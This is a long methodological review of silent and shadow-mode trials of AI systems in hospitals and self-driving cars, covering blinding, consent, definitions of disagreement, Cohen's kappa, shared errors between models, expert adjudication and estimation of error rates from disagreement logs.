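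The effect can be large because researchers would break the blinding for the patients with the highest scores. Suppose a model flags 50 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate under usual care, so 60% of its warnings are right. The researchers alert the ward to the ten most urgent cases. Nine of those patients would have deteriorated, but early treatment prevents it in six. The log then contains 24 deteriorations among the 50 flagged patients, which makes the model look right 48% of the time instead of 60%. Excluding the ten alerted patients still gives too low a figure, 52.5% (21 of 40).

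But the argument from usual care leaves out the fact that someone now knows about the danger. A doctor on the research team who sees strong evidence that a patient is dying arguably still has a duty to help, even if a protocol classes that evidence as research data. Jacobson, Bentley and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research*, discuss a similar duty in studies that collect data from participants' devices, where researchers have to decide how to monitor for harm and when to intervene.

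A related disagreement came up when Nichol, Youssef and colleagues consulted 14 experts about a system that screens children for diabetic eye disease (*Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, 2026). One expert thought it debatable whether researchers could "just sit back and watch" how many children with positive results saw a specialist, or whether they had to make appointments for those who did not. The results in that trial were not hidden. In a silent trial they are, so the family and their doctor don't know there is anything to follow up, and the researcher may be the only person able to act.

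The case for reporting a silent model's finding is strongest when someone can check it without relying on the model. Lu and colleagues built a model that measures the aorta, the body's main artery, on CT scans to find dangerous bulges called aneurysms. Most cause no symptoms until they rupture, and a rupture is usually fatal. If such a model ran silently and found a large aneurysm that the radiologist's report did not mention, another radiologist could confirm it on the scan within minutes, so withholding the finding would be very hard to defend. A risk score for deterioration is harder to check because someone has to go and examine the patient.

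Equipoise can also fade during a trial. If the first three months show that most of the model's urgent warnings were right and came hours before staff reacted, the researchers have less reason to stay silent for another three. They could plan an interim review and agree beforehand which results would end the silent period. Ending it for everyone would be cleaner than making more and more exceptions. Still, three months of good predictions would not prove that acting on them helps patients.

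One way to avoid the dilemma is for nobody to read individual predictions until the outcomes are known. An engineer can check that the model is running from the number and timing of its predictions, without opening any patient's score. Keeping predictions unread seems defensible for an untested model that predicts events a few hours away. It is harder to defend for a slow disease, because a patient whose cancer the model detected in January might still benefit from hearing about it in June. A trial for a slow disease could stay blind until a fixed date and then have doctors review every positive prediction that nobody had followed up.

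With the bedside method used in Toronto, if the child looks dangerously ill before the trainee has seen the model's estimate, the trainee can call the treating team based on the examination, without revealing a prediction. The call may still change the outcome, so the researchers would need to record it.

A rule for breaking the blinding should specify who reads the log, how often they read it, what independent evidence they need before calling anyone, and whom they call. Ward staff also need to know that the absence of a call doesn't mean a patient is well. If they learn that researchers will phone about emergencies, they may be reassured when no one calls, and the trial will then have affected the care of patients who were never flagged.

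Researchers can limit the damage to the data by keeping every exception in the log, with the score, the time of the call and the treatment that followed. In the invented example, they know that 21 of the 40 warnings that led to no call were right, but not how many of the other ten would have been right without a call. The total could be anywhere from 21 to 31 out of 50. The true share therefore lies between 42% and 62%, a wide range that neither of the two single figures shows.

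### Consent

The researchers at Great Ormond Street did not ask each family for consent. A national research authority approved the study as a secondary use of data because it used only anonymised, routinely collected records. The argument for not asking is fairly strong when the predictions cannot affect care. Asking everyone would also distort the sample, since researchers would tend to miss emergency admissions and families who do not speak the hospital's main language.

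Anonymity conflicts with a rule for breaking the blinding, however, because researchers cannot warn the ward about a patient they cannot identify. To make a warning possible, someone at the hospital has to hold a key that links predictions to names, and the ethics committee then has to consider a study that may change treatment. Patients or their families would have more reason to expect an explanation, including whether anyone will be watching the predictions. *From bedside to bench* (2026) reports that no ethical guidance yet exists specifically for research on clinical predictive AI, so committees have to work from general principles.

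Consent becomes more difficult when researchers assign patients to different groups. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) raises this problem for randomized trials in which some patients' doctors may not receive information they could act on. Chislett and colleagues consider a related arrangement, the hold-out set, in which a hospital already uses a model but withholds its scores for some patients so that developers can update the model on outcomes it has not influenced. Those patients go without a tool the hospital has already judged good enough for others, so the hospital can no longer justify withholding the scores by saying that these patients get usual care.

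## Defining a disagreement and choosing which cases to keep

How often a shadow system disagrees with the incumbent depends on what counts as a disagreement. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compared three-second plans from the driving planner VAD with what human drivers did on the same recorded drives. Across several definitions of a bad plan, the share of moments that qualified ranged from about one in eight to about four in five.

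| Definition | Share of moments |
|---|---|
| Over 1 m ahead of or behind the driver after three seconds | 79.2% |
| Over 1 m to the side of the driver after three seconds | 31.5% |
| Plan touches the road boundary where the driver did not | 15.3% |
| Plan passes within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 12.8% |

The first figure is so high because small differences in speed add up. A plan that averages 1.2 km/h faster than the driver ends up a metre ahead after three seconds. That rarely matters except near a stop line or another car's bumper, whereas a metre to the side can put the car in the next lane or against a cyclist. The last row doesn't take the driver's path into account, so it may include cases where the driver passed just as close.

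The sideways gap also varied with the shape of the road, exceeding a metre in 24.7% of cases on nearly straight paths and 52.5% on strongly curved ones. A fleet in the hills could therefore log more disagreements than a fleet running the same software on motorways.

### Braking, manoeuvres and surprise

Engineers can compare speed or braking instead of position. Driessen, Siebinga and colleagues (2024), in *How AI from Automated Driving Systems Can Contribute to the Assessment*, compared speed using Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, though their aim was to assess the human driver. One of the researchers drove three scenes in a simulator. The team then replayed the recordings to Openpilot and compared its target speed with the car's speed.

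In one staged scene, the driver braked gently behind two stationary buses. In another, he braked for them at the last moment, long after Openpilot would have slowed down. In the third, a bus came out from behind a wall and the driver made an emergency stop, reacting at about the same time as Openpilot. A hard-braking trigger would have saved recordings of both the late stop and the emergency stop, but only the late stop produced a large disagreement between the driver and Openpilot. Three staged scenes can't show how often this comparison works in traffic. If Openpilot had also noticed the stationary buses too late, the late stop would have looked justified.

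A comparison of manoeuvres sorts each plan into a category, such as stopping, keeping lane or changing lane. If one plan stops just short of a crossing and the other rolls onto it, they count as different decisions even though they may be only two metres apart. Two plans that brake for the same red light at different moments count as the same decision, even if they are ten metres apart. The difficulty is in defining the borders between categories, such as how far a car must drift before it is changing lanes.

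Some planners give a probability to each of many possible paths. Engineers can then measure how surprising the human's path was with −log p(a_h | x), where p is the probability the planner gave to the human's action a_h in situation x. Suppose the planner gives 55% to overtaking a van and 45% to waiting behind it, and the driver waits. A comparison of first choices logs a disagreement, but the surprise score is low because the planner gave waiting almost the same probability as overtaking. For exact paths, p is a probability density whose size depends on the units, so engineers have to set the threshold for a disagreement from scores on ordinary drives. A planner that spreads its probability over nearly every path will also seldom produce a high score, even if it drives badly.

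Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a similar measure on language models. One model answers a question, and a second computes how improbable the answer's words are under its own predictions. On a broad set of exam questions, this measure ranked wrong answers above right ones with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. The first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59, since it is low when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

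### Matching a risk score to an order

A clinical comparison sets a clinician's recorded action, such as an order for antibiotics, against a model output that depends on the chosen threshold. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* describes a silent trial of a model for detecting mutations in *EGFR*, a gene that affects the choice of lung cancer drug, from pathology images. The laboratory could skip a rapid genetic test when the model's score was extreme enough. On the same 197 samples, the strictest of three threshold settings would have avoided 18% of the rapid tests and the loosest 43%.

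The team also has to decide how close in time a score and an order must be to count as the same decision. Let t_s be the time when the score crosses the threshold and t_o the time of the order. The two match if t_o falls between t_s − a and t_s + b, where a and b are the lengths of the window before and after the crossing.

Suppose the score crosses the threshold at 02:00 and a doctor orders antibiotics at 09:00. If the matching window b is six hours, the log records two disagreements about one patient, a false alarm at 02:00 and a missed case at 09:00. If b is 12 hours, the log records none, but treating the two events as a match hides the model's seven-hour lead, which may be the main reason for wanting the model. A very long window also produces matches by chance, because many patients who stay in intensive care for a week will receive antibiotics at some point.

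Matches in which the order came first need separate treatment. The order may have led to a blood test whose result raised the score, in which case the score depended on the doctor's decision. Storing both times and reporting the disagreement rate for several time windows is safer than storing only "match" or "no match".

When a model runs every hour, its score can cross the alarm threshold many times for one patient. *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* compares two alarm rules for the same model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When a single crossing counted as an alarm, the model flagged about 20% of patients without sepsis and caught 93% of those with it. Requiring several crossings within a sliding window reduced the first figure to about 3% and the second to 88%.

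### Why 98% agreement can mean nothing

Two decision-makers can agree nearly all the time without agreeing about anything difficult, because most patients on most days do not need the treatment in question and most moments of driving call for staying in lane. If the software makes ten plans a second, an hour of driving gives 36,000 comparisons with the driver. If it misses three red lights in that hour and each disagreement lasts two seconds, it still agrees with the driver 99.8% of the time. Counting these disagreements as three events is more informative than counting them as 60 plans.

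*Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* describes a model that used 38,573 imaging reports to predict which cancer patients would start a new drug treatment. Doctors planned a new treatment within 30 days after 9.49% of the reports. The model flagged 52% of those cases and correctly did not flag 90% of the others, which works out to about 86% agreement with the doctors. A rule that never predicted a new treatment would have agreed with them 90.5% of the time.

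Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. It is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of cases in which the two agree. The expected share, p_e, is how often they would agree if each kept its own rate of saying yes but made its choices independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance and negative for anything worse.

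Take 1,000 invented patients. The doctor treats ten of them and the model flags ten, but they are ten different people.

| | Doctor treats | Doctor does not treat |
|---|---|---|
| **Model flags** | 0 | 10 |
| **Model does not flag** | 10 | 980 |

The model and the doctor agree on 980 of the 1,000 patients, so p_o is 0.98, but they never choose the same patient for treatment. By chance, both would say yes in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases and no in 0.99 × 0.99, so p_e is 0.9802. Kappa is (0.98 − 0.9802) / 0.0198, or about −0.01.

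*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* calls this combination of high agreement and low kappa the "kappa paradox". Kappa can differ widely between studies with similar raw agreement. In the cancer study, it was about 0.35. In *AI-enabled digital wound monitoring after cardiac surgery*, a model and clinicians sorted 349 wound photographs by whether they needed priority review, and agreed on 305, or 87.4%. Raw agreement was almost the same as in the cancer study, but clinicians gave priority to about a third of the photographs, so much less agreement would be expected by chance, and kappa was about 0.74.

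Kappa also changes with the base rate, which makes it risky to compare across hospitals. Suppose a model flags 90% of the patients whom doctors treat and 10% of those they do not. If doctors treat half their patients, kappa is 0.80. If they treat 1%, the same model has a kappa of 0.14. Kappa also measures agreement rather than accuracy, so a model that matched every decision the doctors made, including their mistakes, would have a kappa of 1. Publishing the four counts in the table partly helps, because readers can then calculate other measures.

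### Disagreements in which nobody erred

Even a well-chosen threshold will log cases in which both actions were fine. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for alternatives to the one path that a driving log contains. Their program varied each recorded path, simulated the results against the recorded traffic and kept those that passed checks on collisions, comfort and staying on the road. It found 2.61 million acceptable paths in 95,998 scenes, about 27 per scene, although it stopped at 32 per scene. Many of these paths differ only slightly, since two paths had to be only 25 centimetres apart on average, and the recorded traffic could not react to any of them. Still, a planner that chose one of them could easily differ from the driver's path by more than a tight threshold allows.

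Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Waymo dealt with this in *WOD-E2E* by having trained raters score three possible paths in each difficult scene from 0 to 10. A planner earns a path's full score if its own path stays within a zone around the rated one. At normal speeds, the zone after three seconds extends one metre to each side and four metres forward and back, so it allows more variation in timing than in lane position. Across 19 entries in a public contest, closeness to the recorded human path was only mildly related to the raters' scores. Some planners scored badly despite staying near that path, and others scored well after straying from it.

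Medicine has the same problem when two drugs are equally suitable, or when operating now and waiting a month are both reasonable. Such cases shouldn't count as errors by the model or the clinician, but they may still be worth reviewing. Kwong and colleagues suggest that differences between a silent model and usual care can point to possible improvements in care and give researchers new hypotheses.

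### What a trigger leaves out

Triggers such as Tesla's save storage by keeping only the moments that engineers expect to be interesting. The resulting log is not enough to calculate a disagreement rate across all driving or all patients. Two hospitals could each log 50 disagreements, but if one ran the model on 1,000 patients and the other on 20,000, their rates would be 5% and 0.25%.

Each trigger also misses some cases. One that fires on hard braking misses cases where the driver should have braked but didn't, and cases where the software would have braked for a shadow but the driver carried on. If 30% of the crashes in a collection happened on wet roads, the danger of rain is still unknown without the share of all driving that took place in the wet. In a hospital, a record of the model's alerts can show what share of them were right, but not how many deteriorating patients the model missed.

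Xu and colleagues used an automatic search to select 6,888 of 6,391,012 miles of driving, or 0.1%, and human reviewers cut the selection to about 0.03% of the total. If a planner failed in 10% of these rare scenes and only 0.01% of ordinary ones, ordinary driving would still produce about three times as many failures, none of which would be in the dataset.

Selection can begin before any trigger runs. In Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026), the researcher Guo points out that companies choose safe places for their first deployments, so early results do not cover the conditions ordinary drivers face. The triggers also change. According to *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026), the data a large fleet needs keeps changing as engineers find new edge cases and add new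 parts to the software. A jump in logged disagreements may therefore come from a new trigger rather than a change in driving.

### What else to store

A log needs a random sample of the cases in which the system and the incumbent agreed, so that reviewers can look for shared errors. If a model makes 100,000 predictions and disagrees with clinicians on 2,000, a team might keep all the disagreements and a random 1% of the 98,000 agreements, which is 980 cases. Agreements kept because a reviewer found them interesting can't replace the random sample.

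The team also needs the total exposure, such as miles driven or patient-days monitored, broken down by road type, weather or ward. This total should exclude time when the shadow software was off or had crashed. The team should log each case with the model version, threshold and trigger that applied at the time.

Finally, each saved case needs a record of its chance of selection. If a car saves every hard-braking clip and a random 1% of everything else, the chances are 1 and 0.01, and analysts can use them to weight the clips and estimate rates for all driving. Weighting cannot correct for kinds of cases that had no chance of selection. Clips of disagreements should also start early enough to show the cause, which may come well before the gap between the two paths becomes large. Weber and colleagues propose going back from the trigger to a moment when the paths still matched.

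### Arguing machines

*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) proposed using disagreement between two AI systems as an alarm. A second system, trained separately for the same task, checks the first, and a human reviews the cases where they differ. The MIT team published the final version of the study in 2019. In its main test, the primary system was the incumbent, Tesla's first-generation Autopilot, and the secondary was a neural network that computed steering from video but never controlled the car.

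Fridman and colleagues used 420 hours of driving with Autopilot on, recorded in 16 Teslas, with 6,500 disengagements by either the driver or Autopilot. They trained a network to predict the steering angle from changes in the video over the previous second. To measure disagreement, they limited the network's and Autopilot's steering angles to 10 degrees either way, scaled them to run from −1 to 1, and added up the differences over 30 video frames, or one second. The best threshold was a total of 10, an average difference of about 3.3 degrees over that second.

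The alarm counted as correct if it fired during a disengagement period, which ran from five seconds before the disengagement to one second after. The researchers treated all 6,500 disengagements as challenging, took equal numbers of short windows from disengagement periods and from other driving, and found an average error rate of 9.6% across the two, which leaves 90.4%. The paper's summary describes the result differently, as predicting 90.4% of the disengagements that human annotators had labelled as challenging.

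In ordinary driving, windows near a disengagement are much rarer than other windows. The 6,500 six-second periods add up to less than 11 hours, or 2.6% of the 420 hours. If the alarm missed 9.6% of those windows and fired wrongly in 9.6% of the rest, about one warning in five would fall near a disengagement, and the alarm would be falsely on for more than five minutes of every hour. *BATON* (2026), a later benchmark for predicting when drivers take over, uses a stricter test that allows one false alarm per hour. Its best model caught 28% of takeovers.

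The study shows that a fairly simple comparison can help predict when a drive is about to become difficult, without access to Autopilot's internals, which is useful for choosing clips to review. The comparison doesn't show which system was steering correctly. A driver who took over may have disliked both steering angles, or may only have wanted to leave the motorway. Some windows also came from the second after the takeover, when the recorded steering could already be the driver's own.

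The choice of training data probably hid some errors as well. The network learned from periods when Autopilot was keeping the lane, so it could have picked up a tendency to make the same mistakes as Autopilot.

A test on photographs with known labels gives an idea of how common such errors can be. Two image classifiers disagreed on 11,645 of 50,000 pictures. The primary classifier was wrong in 62.4% of those disagreements, so the other 37.6% were false alarms. Disagreement exposed 57.6% of the primary classifier's errors. In the remaining 42.4%, both classifiers gave the same wrong label, and these shared errors made up about 14% of all the labels they agreed on. The researchers calculated that sending every disagreement to a person who always answered correctly would cut the error rate from 25.2% to 10.7%, leaving only the shared errors.

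### Later uses of disagreement between models

*TakeAD* (2025) uses disagreement to collect training examples. One model drives while a rule-based program, standing in for a human expert, runs in "shadow mode". The program takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs from the model's by more than 0.2. The researchers then inspected the recordings by hand and discarded the few in which the program had driven badly. They collected data mainly from types of scene in which the model already scored poorly, so the number of takeovers is little guide to how well the model drives elsewhere.

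Language model developers often have one model check another, and this check also fails when both make the same mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how much disagreement can catch. If the two models' error rates are p_1 and p_2, and both are wrong in a share F of cases, disagreement exposes 1 − F / min(p_1, p_2) of the more accurate model's errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent mistakes coincide in 0.5% of cases, and disagreement exposes 90% of the more accurate model's errors. If the less accurate model makes all of the other's mistakes, disagreement exposes none of them, even though the error rates are the same.

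Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims and found that choosing a checker from a different developer did little to stop both models from accepting the same false claims. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. The accuracy of each model mattered at least as much as the difference between them.

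## Finding out who was right and estimating error rates

To estimate error rates from a disagreement log, someone has to adjudicate each case, which means deciding which action was right. They can compare both actions with a later test result, a written guideline or the judgment of expert reviewers. Some studies skip this step and count the incumbent's action as right.

### Treating the incumbent as the truth

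*Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* describes a one-month silent trial of HemaGuide, a program that recommends treatments for blood cancers, at University Hospital Heidelberg. The researchers ran it on 64 cases just before the hospital's tumour board, a meeting of specialists, discussed them. Two haematologists independently compared each recommendation with the board's decision, which the researchers used as the ground truth. A third haematologist settled their disagreements.

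As in the Toronto kidney trial, this method measures how well the model reproduces the specialists' decisions, not whether it improves on them. If a_h is always counted as the right action, the incumbent never makes a mistake and every disagreement is an error by the system. If a board chose the wrong treatment in 5% of cases, a flawless program would score 95% and could raise its score only by copying the board's mistakes.

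The shortcut is reasonable when the aim is to spread good decisions rather than improve on them, for instance by giving a small hospital the advice a specialist board would give. It is a poor basis for deciding whether a program should replace the board.

*Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system* tested an eye-disease triage program that judges from retinal scans whether a form of macular degeneration is active. The study scored both the program and the clinicians against a reference standard, which senior specialists set after reviewing current and earlier scans and medical records. The clinicians' routine decisions matched the standard in 93.2% of cases and the program's in 85.5%. The specialists changed the original decision in 12 cases where the program and the clinicians had disagreed, and in one where they had agreed. If the researchers had used the clinicians'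 decisions as the truth, the clinicians would have scored 100% and none of these 13 corrections would have been made.

### Later tests and guidelines

A later test can settle a disagreement without anyone judging the original decision. In *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, researchers first scored a program against radiologists' reports on chest X-rays, so any fracture that the program flagged and the report did not mention counted as a false alarm. They then checked 11 of those cases against CT scans from the same hospital visit, because CT shows bone in more detail.

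The 11 cases were chosen partly because a CT scan existed for each. Doctors don't order CT scans at random, so cases like these can show that reports miss fractures, but not how often.

Reviewers can use a guideline to settle a case even when no later test exists, and it makes their judgements more consistent. For example, doctors can use the Centor score, a count of signs that suggest a bacterial infection, to decide whether to test or treat a patient with a sore throat. But guidelines don't cover every patient, and using them to judge cases favours whichever side follows them more literally, so a doctor with a good reason to depart from one can look wrong.

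### Expert reviewers

Many disagreements can't be checked against a later fact, so experts have to judge them. If reviewers know which recommendation came from the AI, their opinion of AI can affect their scores. *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* acknowledges a related problem. Its reference standard may be biased toward the AI because reviewers saw the AI's output while setting it.

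Blinding works only if both recommendations look alike. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists received diagnostic material at random from either a junior radiologist or an AI system and tried to guess the source. They were right in 26.8% of cases, wrong in 24.9% and unsure in the rest, so they could not reliably tell the two apart. A team could blind the reviewers of a disagreement log in the same way by rewriting both actions in one format and shuffling their order. Mixing in agreements would help keep reviewers from expecting a mistake in every case.

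Hindsight is harder to remove. Waymo's raters scored several possible paths for the same driving scene, and they could move back and forth through the recording to see what other road users did next. A rater who knows that a pedestrian will step into the road may mark down a path that was sensible while the pedestrian was still on the pavement.

The scoring rules also affect which path wins. In the scheme Xu and colleagues describe, each path starts with ten points and loses two for a safety violation, a legal violation or a slow reaction, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when several faults occur together. A path with one near miss can therefore score 8, the same as a safe path that brakes needlessly and wastes time. A team that cares mostly about collisions should also record safety separately.

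### Urgent care at Cedars-Sinai

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) used expert review at a virtual urgent care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group, and the company K Health. Before a video visit, each patient answers about 25 questions from K Health's AI in a chat. The AI uses the answers and the patient's medical record to suggest a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient and makes the decisions.

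The study covered 461 visits in June and July 2024 by adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. A visit counted as concordant only if the AI and the physician agreed on the type of diagnosis, the drug and dose, the tests and the referrals. They agreed on all of these in 262 visits, or 56.8%.

Experienced physicians reviewed all 199 non-concordant visits and a random sample of 85 concordant ones. Two reviewers scored each case independently, spending about 20 minutes on it. If their scores differed by more than one level, a third reviewer joined them to discuss the case, and each then recorded a final score. The researchers weighted the results to represent all 461 visits.

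| Rating | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The AI's recommendation scored better than the physician's decision in 20.8% of visits, worse in 11.3%, and the same in 67.9%.

Visits for urinary symptoms made up about a fifth of the sample but accounted for nearly two-thirds of the AI's net advantage. The AI was better in 40.8% of these visits and the physician in 9.2%. One common reason was that physicians had prescribed treatment for patients with repeated infections without ordering a urine test. For respiratory symptoms, the most common kind, the figures were much closer, at 15.9% and 11.7%. Physicians did better when a patient's story changed during the visit, and they avoided some needless trips to the emergency department.

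Physicians at the clinic could see the AI's recommendations by scrolling down, so the AI was not running in shadow mode. Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025) quotes Caroline Goldzweig, one of the study's senior authors, as saying that the major uncertainty is how many physicians looked. Copying good advice would hide cases in which the AI would have done better than the physician, and copying bad advice would hide cases in which it would have done worse. Zeltzer and colleagues consider their result a conservative estimate of how much the AI could improve care, but the data don't show which kind of copying was more common.

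The reviewers also knew which recommendations came from the AI, because the formats differed. K Health paid for the study, and its employees extracted data and took part in the adjudication, although researchers at Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and led the interpretation. The definition of "optimal" included following guidelines, and K Health had built guideline-based rules into its system. Those rules gave the AI an advantage on this test, though including them may be a good way to build a medical AI.

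Some of the scores were also quite subjective. Reviewers needed a third opinion in 114 of the 199 nonconcordant visits. Agreement between reviewers was fairly high (kappa 0.756), but it was calculated from the final scores, after the reviewers had discussed their largest differences. Shahriar, in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, asks whether those discussions tended to help the AI or the physicians. The study does not report this.

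Shahriar also points out that the study excluded 133 of the 639 otherwise eligible visits with complete records, or 21%, because the AI withheld its recommendations. The AI does this when the chance that a patient needs emergency care is neither clearly high nor clearly low, so the study probably left out many of the hardest visits. The results therefore apply to the AI only when it can withhold recommendations in such cases.

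The AI was at a disadvantage because it made its recommendations before the video visit, while the reviewers judged them after reading the whole conversation. Even so, the study is stronger evidence that the AI was competitive with physicians on simple visits than that it was ten percentage points better. The study had no follow-up data to show whether patients would have done better on the AI's advice.

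The study's design was stronger because it included a review of some visits where the AI and the physician agreed. By the study's weighted figures, both gave inadequate or potentially harmful care in about 5% of visits. These shared failures make up more than a third of the AI's poor recommendations, and comparing which of the two did better would not have revealed them.

### The gap and the levels

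For a yes-or-no decision, a little algebra gives the size of the gap between the two error rates. Let n be the number of cases, b the number in which only the system was wrong, c the number in which only the incumbent was wrong, and m the number of shared errors. The error rates are

e_system = (b + m) / n

e_incumbent = (c + m) / n

and subtracting one from the other gives

e_incumbent − e_system = (c − b) / n

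Reviewed disagreements give the gap but neither rate, because m cancels only when one rate is subtracted from the other.

In a hypothetical log of 10,000 cases, the system and the human disagree on 600. Reviewers find that the system was right in 360 of these and the human in 240. The system's error rate is therefore (360 − 240) / 10,000, or 1.2 percentage points, lower than the human's. If the two were never wrong on the same case, the error rates would be 2.4% for the system and 3.6% for the human.

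To estimate the shared errors, the team draws a random sample of 400 of the 9,400 agreements. Reviewers find that both sides were wrong in eight of them, or 2%. If the same share holds for all the agreements, there were about 188 shared errors.

| | System | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in disagreements | 240 | 360 |
| Estimated shared errors | 188 | 188 |
| Estimated total | 428 | 548 |
| Error rate | 4.3% | 5.5% |

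The gap is still 1.2 points, but the system makes nearly twice as many errors as one would estimate from the disagreements alone. That matters if release requires an error rate of at most, say, 3%.

### How certain the estimates are

If the reviewers made no mistakes, the gap is exact for these 10,000 cases. As an estimate for similar cases in future, it has a standard error of

√(b + c − (c − b)² / n) / n

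which is about 0.24 percentage points here. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 1.7 points in the system's favour.

The error rates themselves are less certain than the gap between them because they depend on only eight errors. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion, gives a range of 1.0% to 3.9% for the share of wrong agreements, or about 96 to 366 shared errors. The system's error rate on these cases is then between 3.4% and 6.1%, and the human's is between 4.6% and 7.3%. The overlap between these ranges doesn't make the gap doubtful, because a higher number of shared errors would raise both rates by the same amount.

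If the team had found no errors in the 400 agreements it reviewed, there could still have been up to about 70 shared errors among all the agreements. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3 divided by the sample size, or 0.75%. To halve the width of the interval, the team would need to review roughly four times as many agreements.

Reviewers' mistakes can distort the estimate of shared errors more than the estimate of the gap between the two error rates. If reviewers pick the wrong side in a random 10% of disagreements, the count changes from 360 against 240 to 348 against 252, and the gap shrinks from 1.2 points to about 1.0. But a reviewer who wrongly rejects 2% of correct decisions would report about eight errors in the sample of 400 agreements even if there were none. It is therefore worth having a second reviewer, or a later test result, confirm every apparent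 shared error.

### Borrowing a known error rate

A team that already knows the incumbent's error rate can review only the disagreements. These give the difference between the two error rates, which the team can add to or subtract from the incumbent's rate to get the system's error rate. Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, tried this at the medical device company Medtronic. Its implanted heart monitors send recordings of suspected atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, to a neural network that screens out false alarms. The company wanted to know whether an updated network was better than the existing one.

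The two networks disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts reviewed only those 307. In an earlier test, the old network had a specificity of 72.7%, the share of false alarms it correctly rejected. The disagreements implied that the new network's specificity was 14.8 points higher, or 87.5%. When experts later reviewed all 1,372 recordings in a separate set, the new network's specificity was 88.9%, close to the estimate.

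But the old network's specificity on the second set was 81.4%, almost nine points above the assumed figure, and the gain was only 7.5 points. The estimate was close because its lower starting point and larger gain nearly offset each other. The recordings came from different patients, so both sets of figures may be correct. A random review of agreements in the first set would have shown whether the old network's specificity on that set was 72.7%.

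### Weighting a sampled log

The calculation with 400 agreements is a simple case of inverse-probability weighting. Each reviewed case stands for itself and for similar cases that nobody reviewed. Let π_i be the chance that case i had of being selected for review, and let w_i be 1 if the system was wrong in that case and 0 if it was right. The estimated error rate is

ê_system = (1 / n) × Σ (w_i / π_i)

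where the sum covers only the reviewed cases and n is the number of all cases, reviewed or not. In the example, every disagreement had a selection chance of 1, so each of the system's 240 errors counts once. Each agreement had a chance of 400 / 9,400, so each shared error counts 23.5 times. The total is 240 + 8 × 23.5 = 428, as before. Zeltzer and colleagues did the same when they gave each reviewed concordant visit a weight of 3.08, which is 262 divided by 85.

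More than one of a car's triggers can select the same clip. If one trigger saves a random 1% of all driving and another independently saves half of all hard-braking clips, a hard-braking clip has a selection chance of 1 − 0.99 × 0.5, or 50.5%. Very small selection chances make the estimate unstable, because a single bad clip with a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection counts as a thousand errors. A team can reduce this instability by sampling more heavily from driving in which it expects shared errors, such as night driving in rain.

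### More than two options

With more than two possible actions, a disagreement need not have exactly one wrong side, so reviewers should judge each action separately instead of only choosing a winner. Suppose they sort the 600 disagreements like this:

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Only the system right | 300 |
| Only the human right | 180 |
| Both wrong, in different ways | 70 |
| Both acceptable | 50 |

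The gap is still (300 − 180) / 10,000, or 1.2 percentage points, because the 70 cases where both were wrong add equally to both totals. With the same 188 shared errors, the system's rate is now (180 + 70 + 188) / 10,000, or 4.4%, and the human's is 5.6%.

The cancellation also requires "agreement" to mean that the system and the human chose the same action. A driving log may count two paths as agreeing because they are less than half a metre apart, even though one clips the kerb. The system can then be wrong and the human right in a case logged as an agreement, so the disagreements alone no longer give the whole gap in error rates. Reviewers can catch this by also scoring both paths in the sample of agreements.

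### Measures that need more than the disagreements

The gap in overall accuracy between two models is unusually easy to estimate. Their F1 scores are harder to compare. F1 is a common measure that combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are right. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) shows that reviewing every disagreement may not even reveal which model has the better F1 score.

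In one example, two models classify ten items, four of which are truly positive. They agree that three items are positive and four are negative. Model A calls the remaining three positive and model B calls them negative, and only one of these is truly positive. Model B therefore gets one more item right than model A, whatever the truth about the items they agree on. But which model has the better F1 score depends on how they classified the other three true positives, which are among the items they agree on. If both models called them positive, B scores 0.86 and A scores 0.80. If both called them negative, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.

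Fernández-Barrios and colleagues then examined 3,200 pairs of models on existing datasets. In the part they had set aside for the main test, labelling every disagreement still left about a fifth of the comparisons in which either model could have been better by at least 0.01. Labelling a few agreements as well was usually enough to choose between the models. When they accepted a loss of up to 0.01, their best method needed 75 labels out of 500 on average, including those for the disagreements.

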